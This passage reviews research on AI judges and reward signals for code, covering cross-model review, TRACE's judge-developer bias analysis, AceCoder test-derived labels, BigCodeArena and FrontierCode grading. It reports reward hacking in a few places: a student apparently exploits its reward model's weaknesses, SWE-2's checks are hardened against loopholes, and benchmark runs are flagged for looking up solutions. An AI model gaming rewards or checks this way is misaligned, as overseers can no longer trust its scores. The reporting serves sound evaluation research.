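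*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a check with newer models and hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 medium and hard contest problems. Each model then reviewed both sets of drafts without running anything, and returned either the original or a corrected version. The last column shows what would happen if a developer followed CodeFavor's rule and always labelled the reviewer's version as better, counting only the problems where exactly one of the two versions passed.

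| Writer | Reviewer | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken | Labels that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 | 19% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts considerably, so using one model as both writer and reviewer isn't always a mistake. It did much more harm when it reviewed a stronger writer's drafts, where a rule that favours the revision would have got four labels in five wrong. The numbers are small, and a reviewer here has to write a good program as well as find faults. Still, the results suggest a developer should first consider whether the reviewer is better than the writer, and should run tests on both versions whenever possible.

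A second model may catch errors that the first misses even when it is no better a reviewer, but the evidence for this is weak. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of them, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a more capable reviewer, since the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Song also could not verify the records of the same-model reviews.

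### Do people still lead on correctness?

Even in 2024, the human lead over models depended on the task. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. Other experienced contractors then reviewed the code, which they could run, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. Both ChatGPT and a version trained to critique code still caught substantially more of the bugs. The contractors who planted the bugs were asked to choose ones that a model critic missed at least once in three tries, which should have made the test harder for the models.

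This is compatible with CodePrefBench. A reviewer who lists many possible problems has more chances to name the real one. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' shortfall mainly to their shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries. Longer critiques also contained more invented bugs. An invented bug wastes a reader's time in an open review, but it can reverse the label when the reviewer is choosing between two programs, as it did with the palindromes.

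In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions from HumanEval, each with an assertion, a line of code that checks whether a function's result is right. The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. They spent longer on the incorrect assertions they caught (123 seconds) than on those they accepted (97 seconds). Explanatory comments gave no overall benefit, and incomplete ones made the programmers more confident without making them more accurate.

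Some of these errors were systematic. One incorrect assertion about finding the common elements of two lists looked plausible, and only 10% of the programmers who saw it caught the error. If three such programmers voted, the majority would catch it about 3% of the time, so voting would make the label worse.

Models that read code without running it tend to make the opposite error, rejecting code that is correct. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models on HumanEval, MBPP and a set of small buggy programs, and found that they often did this, especially under more elaborate prompts. In some settings they hardly ever accepted a faulty program. This strictness does less harm when a model compares two programs, because it must still pick the better one even if it doubts both.

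No one seems to have rerun CodePrefBench's correctness pairs with current models, but developers have very probably lost their lead over models in judging the correctness of short, self-contained functions. A model that can reliably solve a task has a sound basis for choosing between two attempts at it. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote passing programs for 91.4% of the contest problems in Xiang and colleagues' experiment, and most of CodePrefBench's tasks are far easier than those.

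The evidence from larger projects is less clear. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) reports that the best AI review agents catch about a third of the known defects in real Python repositories. That figure covers only agents, so it doesn't show whether people would find more. The benchmark does show that opinion can differ widely from measurement. Gemini Code Assist's comments counted as useful 78.0% of the time, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects.

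## TRACE: model judges compared with developers' own choices

The human preferences in CodePrefBench came from annotators comparing programs for tasks they had been given. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) used choices developers made during their own work, and tested how well 13 model judges could predict them. Their method, TRACE, measures how often each judge agrees with the developers, then draws up criteria that distinguish the paired answers, and finally estimates how much weight developers and judges give to each criterion.

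### Where the choices came from

TRACE covers three ways of working with a coding model, with about 500 pairs of answers for each. The code completion pairs come from an extension for the VS Code editor, described in *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025). While a developer types, the extension shows two suggestions from different models, one above the other. Pressing Tab inserts the top one and Shift+Tab the bottom one. Developers took a median of seven seconds to choose.

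These human labels also have a position bias. The extension shuffled the suggestions, yet developers took the top one 86% of the time. To exclude choices made without reading both, Mittal and colleagues kept only cases where the developer took the bottom suggestion. These are a minority of the votes but probably the clearest ones, since a developer who usually presses Tab to accept the top suggestion needs a reason to choose the other.

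The edits come from a similar extension, which Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) used to build the benchmark *EDIT-Bench*. A developer highlights some code, types an instruction and picks one of two rewritten versions. The instructions are often as brief as "fix this" or a pasted error message.

The chat answers come from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better reply. Mittal and colleagues kept single questions that asked for code changes and that both models answered with code in the same language. Two chat answers typically differed in 123 lines, compared with 9 for two edits and 5 for two completions.

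### Two ways to count agreement

Seven of the judges were general models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Four were language models trained to judge, and two were reward models, which score each answer separately. The eleven that wrote verdicts judged each pair of answers in both orders.

TRACE reports two accuracy figures for each judge:

consistent accuracy = pairs where it chose the developer's answer both times / pairs where it gave the same verdict both times,

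overall accuracy = pairs where it chose the developer's answer both times / all pairs.

On completions, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 408 of 500 pairs, and chose the developer's answer on 278 of those. Its consistent accuracy is therefore 68.1% (278 of 408) and its overall accuracy 55.6% (278 of 500).

The second figure counts every contradictory verdict as an error, which lowers the score a judge would get by chance. A judge that tossed a coin each time would choose the developer's answer twice on 25% of pairs, choose the other answer twice on 25%, and contradict itself on the rest, for an overall accuracy of 25% and a consistent accuracy of 50%. Reward models can't contradict themselves, so for them chance is 50% on both measures. This is why a small reward model, GRM-Gemma-2B, has the highest overall accuracy on completions (60.8%), even though Claude Sonnet 4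 was right more often when its two verdicts agreed.

The table gives consistent accuracy for six of the judges, with the share of pairs it covers in brackets.

| Judge | Completion | Edits | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% (82%) | 54.0% (72%) | 64.5% (81%) |
| GPT-5 | 62.7% (86%) | 53.4% (76%) | 62.3% (83%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 62.2% (83%) | 53.8% (77%) | 65.6% (88%) |
| Skywork Critic (70B) | 63.3% (77%) | 56.1% (57%) | 61.9% (83%) |
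| Selene 1 (70B) | 62.0% (74%) | 54.4% (56%) | 67.4% (36%) |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 60.8% (100%) | 45.8% (100%) | 53.4% (100%) |

The best results were 68.1% for completion, 56.1% for edits and 67.4% for chat. It's doubtful that any judge did much better than guessing on edits. Skywork Critic's 56.1% is based on 285 pairs, and a guessing judge would score at least that high about 2% of the time. If 13 judges guessed independently, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one scoring that high.

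Selene 1 had the best chat result, but it gave a usable, consistent verdict on only 181 of the 500 pairs, probably the easier ones. Someone who needs a label for every pair would do better with GPT-5 mini. If a coin toss settles the pairs without such a verdict, GPT-5 mini matches the developers' choices on about 64% of all chat pairs and Selene 1 on about 56%. By the same calculation, the best judge reaches about 65% on completions and 54% on edits.

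Judges' scores on general tests predicted these results poorly. Skywork Critic scored 93.3% on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for reward models and judges, but scored lower on all three kinds of developer choice.

### How well other people predicted the choices

Mittal and colleagues also compared the developers' choices with the majority choice of a few annotators, on 30 examples of each kind. The intervals in the table are 95% margins calculated from those sample sizes.

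| | People's agreement with the developer | 95% interval | Best consistent judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 83.3% | 66% to 93% | 68.1% | 15.2 points |
| Edits | 66.7% | 49% to 81% | 56.1% | 10.5 points |
| Chat | 70.0% | 52% to 83% | 67.4% | 2.6 points |

All three intervals include the best judge's score, so these figures can't establish that people predict developers' choices better than models do. They show almost no gap in chat, but the paper reports one of 12.4 points because it uses overall accuracy, which counts the judges' contradictory verdicts as errors.

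For edits, several people who read the same two answers failed to predict a third of the developers' choices, so some of those choices were probably based on something outside the text or were nearly arbitrary.

### What developers and judges gave weight to

For the second step, GPT-4o read batches of pairs and listed how the answers differed. Three engineers also explained their own choices on 30 examples each of completions, edits and chat. A model then merged these lists into ten criteria for each kind.

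GPT-5.1 scored every pair on each criterion. Written so that a positive number favours the first answer, a score s is 1 if the first answer did better, −1 if the second did, and 0 if they were level or GPT-5.1 changed its mind when the order changed. The third step fits a logistic regression:

log-odds of choosing the first answer = β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + β₁₀s₁₀.

Each β is the weight on one criterion. Mittal and colleagues fitted these weights once to the developers' choices and once to each judge's verdicts, then subtracted the developers' weights from the judge's. A positive gap means the judge gives a criterion more weight than developers do.

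A judge's own description of what it values may be wrong, though asking for one would be simpler. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), models named a preferred style, such as more comments or fewer, and then chose between two programs written in those styles. GPT-5 mini's choice matched its stated preference only 25% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's only 27%.

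These are the main gaps that TRACE found, for the judges where they were statistically significant.

| Criterion | Gap between judge and developers |
|---|---|
| Completion: functional and logical fit | GRM-Gemma-2B +0.69, PairRM +0.67, GPT-5 +0.57, GPT-5 mini +0.52 |
| Completion: explicit, clear code | Prometheus 2 −0.92, GRM-Gemma-2B −0.72, Skywork Critic −0.61, GPT-5 mini −0.58, GPT-5 −0.50 |
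| Edits: explicit, clear code | DeepSeek-R1 −0.53, Llama-3.1-70B −0.43, Skywork Critic +0.49 |
| Chat: explanation of the code | GPT-5 +0.36, o3-mini +0.33, GPT-4o +0.30, Skywork Critic +0.28 |
| Chat: domain-specific detail | o3-mini −0.74, Prometheus 2 −0.70, GPT-5 mini −0.63 |

One completion pair shows the first two gaps occurring together. A developer was writing a method called stockSpan, which takes a list of daily share prices and counts, for each day, the consecutive days just before it with prices no higher than that day's. One suggestion looped over every day in the same way. The other set the first day's result to 1 and started its loop on the second day. GPT-5.1 scored the first suggestion better on functional fit and the second better on clarity. The developer took the second, but five of the eight judges with a consistent verdict preferred the first.

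GPT-5's gaps on these two criteria both make it more likely to choose the first suggestion, and they add up to 1.07. If developers were evenly split on such a pair and the suggestions were equal on everything else, GPT-5 would choose the first about 75% of the time.

In chat, the judges gave more credit than developers did for explaining the code, and less for suiting the solution to the particular problem. Mittal and colleagues describe this as judges preferring longer explanations and people shorter ones, although the judges' prompt included an instruction to ignore length. Newer models may not share the judges' preference for longer explanations, since the 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested gave padded answers lower scores.

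### How firm the criteria are

"Functional fit" is GPT-5.1's assessment, and nobody ran the code to check it. In the stockSpan pair, GPT-5.1 marked the second suggestion down for treating the first day separately, but that doesn't mean the suggestion fails. The judges may agree with GPT-5.1 more than developers do about which code is functional. That would raise the judges' weight on this criterion even if developers cared just as much about code that works.

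Chance could also account for some of the gaps. Mittal and colleagues compared 13 judges on 30 criteria and found 35 of the 390 gaps significant at the 95% level, but about 20 would pass that test by chance. Their test also allows for error in each judge's weight but treats the developers' weight as exact. With 500 pairs, half of them differing on a criterion, each weight has a standard error of at least 0.13, so a gap smaller than about 0.35 could easily be chance.

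By that standard, the gaps on clarity and domain-specific detail are reasonably solid, while those on explanations in chat are borderline. Four judges overweight explanations, but their agreement adds less support than it seems to, because all four are compared with the same estimate for developers. If that estimate is too low, every judge will appear to overweight explanations. In edits, most judges undervalued clear code, but Skywork Critic overvalued it and still had the highest consistent accuracy.

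### Poor judgement or missing context

These gaps could mean that the judges rank code badly, or that they lacked information the developer had. For completions and edits, the judges saw the surrounding file but not the rest of the project, the team's conventions or what the developer planned to write next. In stockSpan, for example, the developer knew whether the count should include the day itself, as it usually does, or only earlier days. Setting the first result to 1 is right only if the day itself is included.

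Context matters for edits. When Chi and colleagues varied whether models received the highlighted code and the cursor position, the share of edits that passed tests changed by up to 11%. Some instructions were too ambiguous to include in the benchmark, even with the full file.

However, the annotators in the 30-example check weren't the original developers either. If they read the same material as the judges, their 83.3% on completions suggests that the file contained clues the judges missed or undervalued. In chat, people and judges did about equally well, and on edits both did poorly, so missing information or personal taste is a better explanation there. These explanations seem more likely than the alternatives, but there are too few examples to confirm them.

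*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) gives firmer evidence that judges can have the information and weigh it wrongly. The researchers compared the choices of a judge built on Qwen2.5-VL-32B with human votes on a fifth of a dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised what people had cared about and the judge had missed, and the researchers added this summary to the judge's prompt. On the remaining pairs, agreement with people rose from 60.4% to 63.3%, and to 64.4% with separate guidance for each type of task.

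The judge received no new information about any individual pair, so those four points came from weighing the same evidence differently. Comparing the answers one criterion at a time, and discarding criteria whose verdict flipped with the order of the answers, brought agreement to 66.3%. Having a model invent criteria and score each answer separately lowered agreement to between 48.1% and 55.0%. These votes came from users who could run the code, and a tie was a possible answer, so the percentages aren't comparable with TRACE's.

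Guidance of this kind can only teach a judge what people generally prefer, and on some questions developers have no general preference. Mokhova and colleagues had 73 developers rate 2,944 pairs of Python programs from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second), with three developers on each pair. Both programs solved the task but differed in one respect, such as how heavily they were commented. On comments, two developers' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.93 points on average, almost the same as the 1.94 expected if they had picked numbers at random. They agreed somewhat more on readability, where the average difference was 1.49.

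Five models then rated the same pairs. GPT-5 mini's ratings had much the same overall spread as the developers', but on individual pairs it was 1.85 points away from the developers' average, while a fourth developer would have been about 1.4 points away. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly as close as a fourth developer would have been, at 1.49 points. In disagreements about efficiency, the researchers found that GPT-5 mini sometimes assumed circumstances the task hadn't mentioned, such as favouring code that is fast on average when a developer had the worst case in mind.

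### What developers' choices can be used for

A judge that disagrees with developers isn't necessarily wrong about the code. Chi and colleagues ranked ten models by Copilot Arena votes, and this ranking correlated at 0.1 or less with those from most test-based benchmarks. In a small survey in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (Szych and Schwerk, 2026), six of ten developers said they would rather work with Claude Opus 4's program than with DeepSeek-V3's, which had done better on tests. *SWE-IF* (2025) reports that a combination of instruction following and correctness predicts people's votes on chat answers better than either does alone.

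So a teacher that gives extra weight to function may suit a developer who wants a more accurate student, although tests would work better. For a completion tool that succeeds when people accept its suggestions, the same labels would train the student towards the wrong style. The tool's developer could collect a few hundred choices from its users, compare them with the teacher's verdicts and put the differences into the teacher's prompt, as *CriterAlign* did.

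All 13 judges in TRACE date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have tested newer ones on the same pairs. The order of the answers affects current models less, so they would probably give fewer contradictory verdicts, and that alone would raise their overall accuracy. It is harder to predict whether their consistent verdicts would match developers' choices more often. GPT-5 is far better at coding than Llama-3.1-70B, but its consistent accuracy on completions was almost the same (62.7% against 62.0%), so greater coding skill may not help much in predicting what a particular developer will accept.

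Larger sets of human choices have since become available. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides 6,858 votes between pairs of model-built websites, cast by users who had spent at least a minute trying them out. These votes are better informed than a seven-second choice between two suggestions because the users have seen what the code does.

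## AceCoder and BigCodeArena: labels based on running the code

The judges in TRACE read code without running it, and many of the developers chose within seconds. Running the code gives better evidence of what it does. Test results can replace a teacher's opinion as the label, or people can try the programs before they vote.

### Anthropic's 2021 experiment

Anthropic tried training on test results before model judges were common. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, collected about 500,000 Python functions from public projects, keeping only those whose tests ran at least half of the function's lines. They kept each function's definition and description, discarded the original code, and had models with up to 13 billion parameters each write eight new versions. They tested these versions and paired those that passed with those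 that failed. Models wrote both programs in every pair, so a reward model couldn't pick the winner by telling human code from model code, as it could with CodePrefBench's correctness pairs.

The team trained a reward model on these pairs and another model to imitate only the working versions. Each then ranked 100 new programs for each function in a test set, the reward model by its scores and the imitation model by average log-probability per token, as in RRTF. The reward model's top-ranked program passed its tests little more often than the imitation model's. In some settings the reward model's top choice got worse as it had more programs to choose from, much like the over-optimisation in AlpacaFarm.

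Preference training did much better than imitation on tasks with many degrees of quality, such as ranking summaries. Askell and colleagues explain that imitation has to use either a small set of the best examples or a larger set that includes mediocre ones. Pass-or-fail labels largely avoid that trade-off, because every working program counts as a good example. Their models had also already been trained on a lot of Python, which made imitation hard to beat. They add that code quality, unlike passing tests, seems to be a matter of degree, so preference training may help more there.

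### How AceCoder makes tests and labels

Few programming exercises come with good tests, and hiring people to write them is expensive. In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite about 124,000 Python exercises as self-contained problems and write around 20 tests for each. Each test pairs an input with an expected output.

Many of these tests were wrong. The team had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a stronger coding model, write one program per problem, then deleted every test that the program failed. They also dropped problems with fewer than five tests left. This left about 89,000 problems and 1.39 million tests.

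Next, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote 16 programs for each problem, and the team ran the tests on all of them. If s is the share of tests a program passes, program i is preferred to program j only when

s_i > 0.8, s_i − s_j > 0.4 and s_j > 0.

A program that passes nine tests out of ten therefore beats one that passes only one, whereas PanGu-Coder2's four outcomes rank the two equally. A program that passes all ten is not ranked against one that passes seven, because a small gap may not mean much. The team left out programs that passed no tests because many had failed due to a small syntax error or a missing package. The rule produced about 307,000 pairs from 46,618 problems and no labels for the remaining problems, which were nearly half of the total.

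These labels avoid several of the biases that affect model judges. GPT-4o-mini wrote the tests without seeing the programs they would compare, so it couldn't favour one for its position, comments or familiar style. The same model wrote every program, so authorship couldn't predict the label either.

### How a wrong test reverses a label

The teacher's mistakes can still affect the labels through the tests it writes. In the earlier request for the second-largest distinct number in a list, program B is correct and program C doesn't remove duplicates. Suppose GPT-4o-mini overlooks the word "distinct" and writes ten tests, one of which uses the list 5, 5, 3 and expects 5 instead of 3. Program C passes all ten and B passes nine. Ranking by pass rate alone would put C over B, but AceCoder's rule gives no label because the gap is only 0.1.

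The rule doesn't help when the same misreading affects many tests. For example, if five of the ten tests have a repeated largest number, the label also depends on whether Qwen2.5-Coder-32B removes duplicates in the program it writes for the filter.

| Expected outputs in the five tests | Qwen's program | Tests kept | B passes | C passes | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 10 | 10 | 5 | B over C |
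| Right | Makes C's mistake | 5 | 5 | 5 | None |
| Wrong | Right | 5 | 5 | 5 | None |
| Wrong | Makes C's mistake | 10 | 5 | 10 | C over B |

The filter prevents a reversed label unless both models make the same mistake. If each model independently overlooked "distinct" on 10% of such problems, both would overlook it on 1%. If Qwen overlooked it on half of the problems where GPT-4o-mini did, both would overlook it on 5%. Hard or badly worded problems are likely to mislead both models, and the resulting label errors are systematic because they always favour the program based on the shared misreading.

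The filter can also delete the only tests that separate a correct program from a faulty one, as in the second row. Those tests may never be written at all, because writing a test for an unusual case requires thinking of it. Salesforce tested twelve frontier models on VIBEPASS, a benchmark of 173 cases, drawn mostly from medium and hard contest problems, whose tasks include writing an input that triggers the fault. It found the models unreliable at catching bugs that appear only in edge cases.

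Even so, filtering the tests improved AceCoder's results on average. When choosing among 16 programs by Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model trained on filtered tests achieved an average benchmark score of 47.7%, compared with 45.2% for one trained on unfiltered tests. For programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the average rose by only 0.9 points, and the HumanEval+ score fell by 3.0 points.

### What AceCoder's reward model added

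The team trained reward models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and used them to choose the best of 64 programs on standard benchmarks, without running the benchmarks' tests. The table gives average scores. The last column shows the score from always choosing a working program when at least one of the 64 works.

| Model writing the programs | Single answer | Chosen by 7B reward model | Chosen by 32B reward model | Perfect choice |
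|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 24.8% | 38.6% | 41.7% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9% | 49.3% | 49.8% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 59.2% | 78.9% |

The weaker writers gained most. With Llama's programs, the 7-billion-parameter reward model achieved about 27% of the possible improvement, and with Qwen's about 11%.

Three general reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench did much worse than AceCoder's smaller reward model. When choosing among 16 of Llama's programs, they averaged between 37.3% and 42.5%, compared with 47.7% for AceCoder's model. The lowest-scoring of the three was clearly worse than taking a single answer from Llama.

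These gains are consistent with the 2021 experiment because the two used different baselines. Askell and colleagues compared their reward model with a model trained to imitate working programs, while Zeng and colleagues compared theirs with a single answer from a model without that training. AceCoder's labels help in choosing programs, but training a model to imitate working programs might have provided some of the same benefit.

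The results for reinforcement learning were more modest. AceCoder trained three students, using either the 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores or test results as the reward.

| Student | Before training | Trained on reward model's scores | Trained on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6% | 51.5% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4% | 49.1% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2% | 55.3% | 55.9% |

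The base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, gained the most. But even after training on tests, it scored lower than Qwen's instruction-tuned version did before this training.

Training on the reward model's scores raised that base model's HumanEval result from 61.6% to 83.5% but lowered its result on LiveCodeBench, a set of harder problems, from 28.7% to 25.7%. Zeng and colleagues suspect the student learned to exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Training on test results instead left LiveCodeBench almost unchanged, at 28.5%.

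The reward model is therefore most useful for new requests that have no tests. When a developer already has tests for the training problems, a reward model trained on the test results only approximates those tests.

In the reinforcement-learning runs that used the tests directly, a program received a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise, so the 0.4 margin no longer protected against wrong tests. In the example with a single wrong test, the faulty program C would receive 1 and the correct program B would receive 0.

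### BigCodeArena: voting after using the program

Tests work best when a program has a definite right output. It may be easier to have people try out a web page or a game. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BIGCODEARENA*, built a public website for this on top of Chatbot Arena. A user types a request, two unnamed models write code, and the site runs both programs. Users can click through the results and edit the code, then vote for one answer, a tie or "both bad". The site waits until both programs are ready before showing either, so that users don't reward the faster model.

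In five months, BigCodeArena logged more than 14,000 conversations with ten models, covering ten programming languages. The team also recruited 15 volunteers with programming expertise and gave them voting guidelines. To get reliable votes, the researchers kept only the 4,731 conversations with at least two rounds in which the code had run. On average, users spent about 32 seconds trying out pages built with React, a common web framework, and made 12 key presses and 6 clicks.

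One user asked for an event planner, then picked a date, filled in the form and checked that the planner accepted a test event. In the next round, the user called the page boring and asked for emojis and brighter colours. A vote can reflect both function and appearance, so it isn't a measurement of correctness.

### Judges with and without the results

The team turned the votes into BigCodeReward, a benchmark for model judges. Fifteen judges chose the better answer or declared a tie, once with the code alone and once with the code plus the program's text output or a screenshot. With three options, random guessing would score about 33%.

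Seeing the results of running the code helped 13 of the 15 judges. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did best, matching 66.2% of votes, up from 58.7% with the code alone. GPT-4o gained the most, rising from 54.6% to 63.8%. But two versions of InternVL3, an open model that can read images, got much worse. The larger one fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. Developers should therefore check that a judge can use screenshots before supplying them.

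The table shows the average accuracy of all 15 judges on each kind of task.

| Task | Code alone | With results |
|---|---|---|
| Diagrams | 52.1% | 62.3% |
| Problem solving | 49.4% | 55.9% |
| Scientific computing | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Games | 56.7% | 59.6% |
| Web design | 56.8% | 57.8% |
| Creative coding | 62.8% | 62.7% |

On these averages, problem solving and scientific computing gained more than games, although Zhuo and colleagues name diagrams and games as the tasks that gained most. The two InternVL3 models lower the averages. Without them, web design gains 3.4 points and creative coding 2.9, still the two smallest gains.

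Diagrams probably gained most because their source code, a list of boxes and arrows, gives little idea of the finished layout, while one picture shows all of it. For web pages and games, the judges saw only the opening screen, which can't show whether the event planner's form works or how a game plays. The researchers suggest using agents that operate the program before judging it.

Even the best judge disagreed with about a third of the votes. Each vote came from one person, so some of that disagreement must reflect personal taste. As in TRACE, a stronger coding model wasn't necessarily a better judge. When shown the results of running the code, GPT-4o-mini matched 64.5% of votes and the more capable GPT-4.1 only 60.0%, a difference well beyond what chance would explain with this many votes.

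The team also used a judge to rank newer models automatically in a benchmark called AutoCodeArena. The judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared each model's programs with GPT-4.1's after seeing both run. The team left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the ranking to avoid self-preference. GPT-5 came first, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 tied for second. The judge may still prefer other Claude models, so the second-place result is less certain than GPT-5's lead.

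### What tests leave out

Two programs can behave identically and still differ in how easy they are to maintain. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a C++ project. The task was to create a function, LOG_WARNING, that prints warnings to the standard error stream, and to use it for every warning in the project. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through LOG_WARNING and wrote the rest directly to the error stream.

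The output is correct, so a test that compares output would pass. But if someone later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of each message will go there, so the project's maintainer would refuse to merge the code.

FrontierCode is a benchmark meant to measure whether a maintainer would accept a model's change to a project. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built it with more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects, who each spent over 40 hours per task. The benchmark combines tests with model graders.

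| Property | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Runs tests; on open-ended tasks, a model first adapts them to the names and wording in the change |
| Existing features, build and formatting | Runs the project's own commands |
| Quality of the tests the agent wrote | Runs them on the old code, where they should fail |
| Scope | Limits which files may change and by how much, sometimes with a model's help |
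| Code quality | Has a model review the change against a written criterion |

Maintainers mark each criterion as a blocker, meaning they would not merge a change that fails it, or a non-blocker, which affects only the change's quality. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a run also scores zero if a check flags it for unfair use of the internet, such as looking up the solution.

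The model grader has a narrower job here than a teacher that ranks programs, because a maintainer has already decided which properties matter and how much. The grader therefore can't give explanations or clarity more weight than the maintainer does, as some of TRACE's judges did. It can still misjudge whether a change meets a criterion, and wrongly failing a good change on a single blocker reduces its score to zero. In a hypothetical task with five model-graded blockers, if the grader wrongly fails good changes on each blocker 5% of the time and the errors are independent, about 23% of good changes will score zero.

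To reduce such errors, the maintainers check whether a deliberately bad solution can pass, then write a valid solution that differs from the reference to see whether the criteria wrongly reject it. They also write four solutions of varying quality and check that the scores separate them. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than on SWE-Bench Pro, an earlier benchmark, but they also describe the 81% as a reduction in false positives alone. They don't report how often the grades match maintainers' decisions on real contributions, which would be a more direct check.

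### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) keeps this method but has larger tasks, 55% more projects and 43% more blockers. It also gives more weight to thoroughness. If a request describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a related part, a good change should fix both. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because reviewers found mistakes in the merged versions.

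| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the new version. This is a rubric score, so it doesn't mean that maintainers would merge about half of the model's changes.

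The leading models lost about ten points between versions, while the others in the table lost 19 or more. A teacher that does well on short, fully specified problems may therefore miss what a maintainer expects in a large project. But FrontierCode measures how well models write changes, and a model may recognise a good change more easily than it can write one.

### Success checks in training

The same kinds of check can supply a reward during training. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes how the company trained its own coding model by reinforcement learning, starting from the open model Kimi K3. The reward for one attempt is

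R = S − λ_e C,

where S is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is its cost, and λ_e sets the penalty for cost at each level of effort that a user can choose. With an illustrative penalty of 0.1 per dollar, a successful attempt that costs $2 earns 0.8, a successful one that costs $5 earns 0.5, and a failed one that costs $1 earns −0.1.

If two attempts both succeed, this reward is higher for the cheaper one. Readability and fit with the project can affect the reward only if the checks that decide S include them. A developer could include them by using FrontierCode's blockers, so that an attempt succeeds only if it passes the tests and a model grader finds no reason to refuse the change. The developer could then use non-blockers to rank the successful attempts, much as Posterior-GRPO counts a model's scores only when the code is correct.

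The checks also have to be hard for the student to game. Cognition used earlier versions of SWE-2 to find and fix weaknesses in its checks over several rounds. A model is well placed to find loopholes that it would exploit, but it may miss mistakes that it doesn't recognise, as in AceCoder's filter.

Training raised the model's score on FrontierCode 1.1 by 5.8 points, to 50.0%. On version 2.0, which came out after SWE-2, the trained model led Kimi K3 by 6.2 points, so the gain carried over to larger tasks with stricter criteria. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checks, because Cognition also used three times as many training environments as it had for its previous model and added extra instructions for the model to follow.
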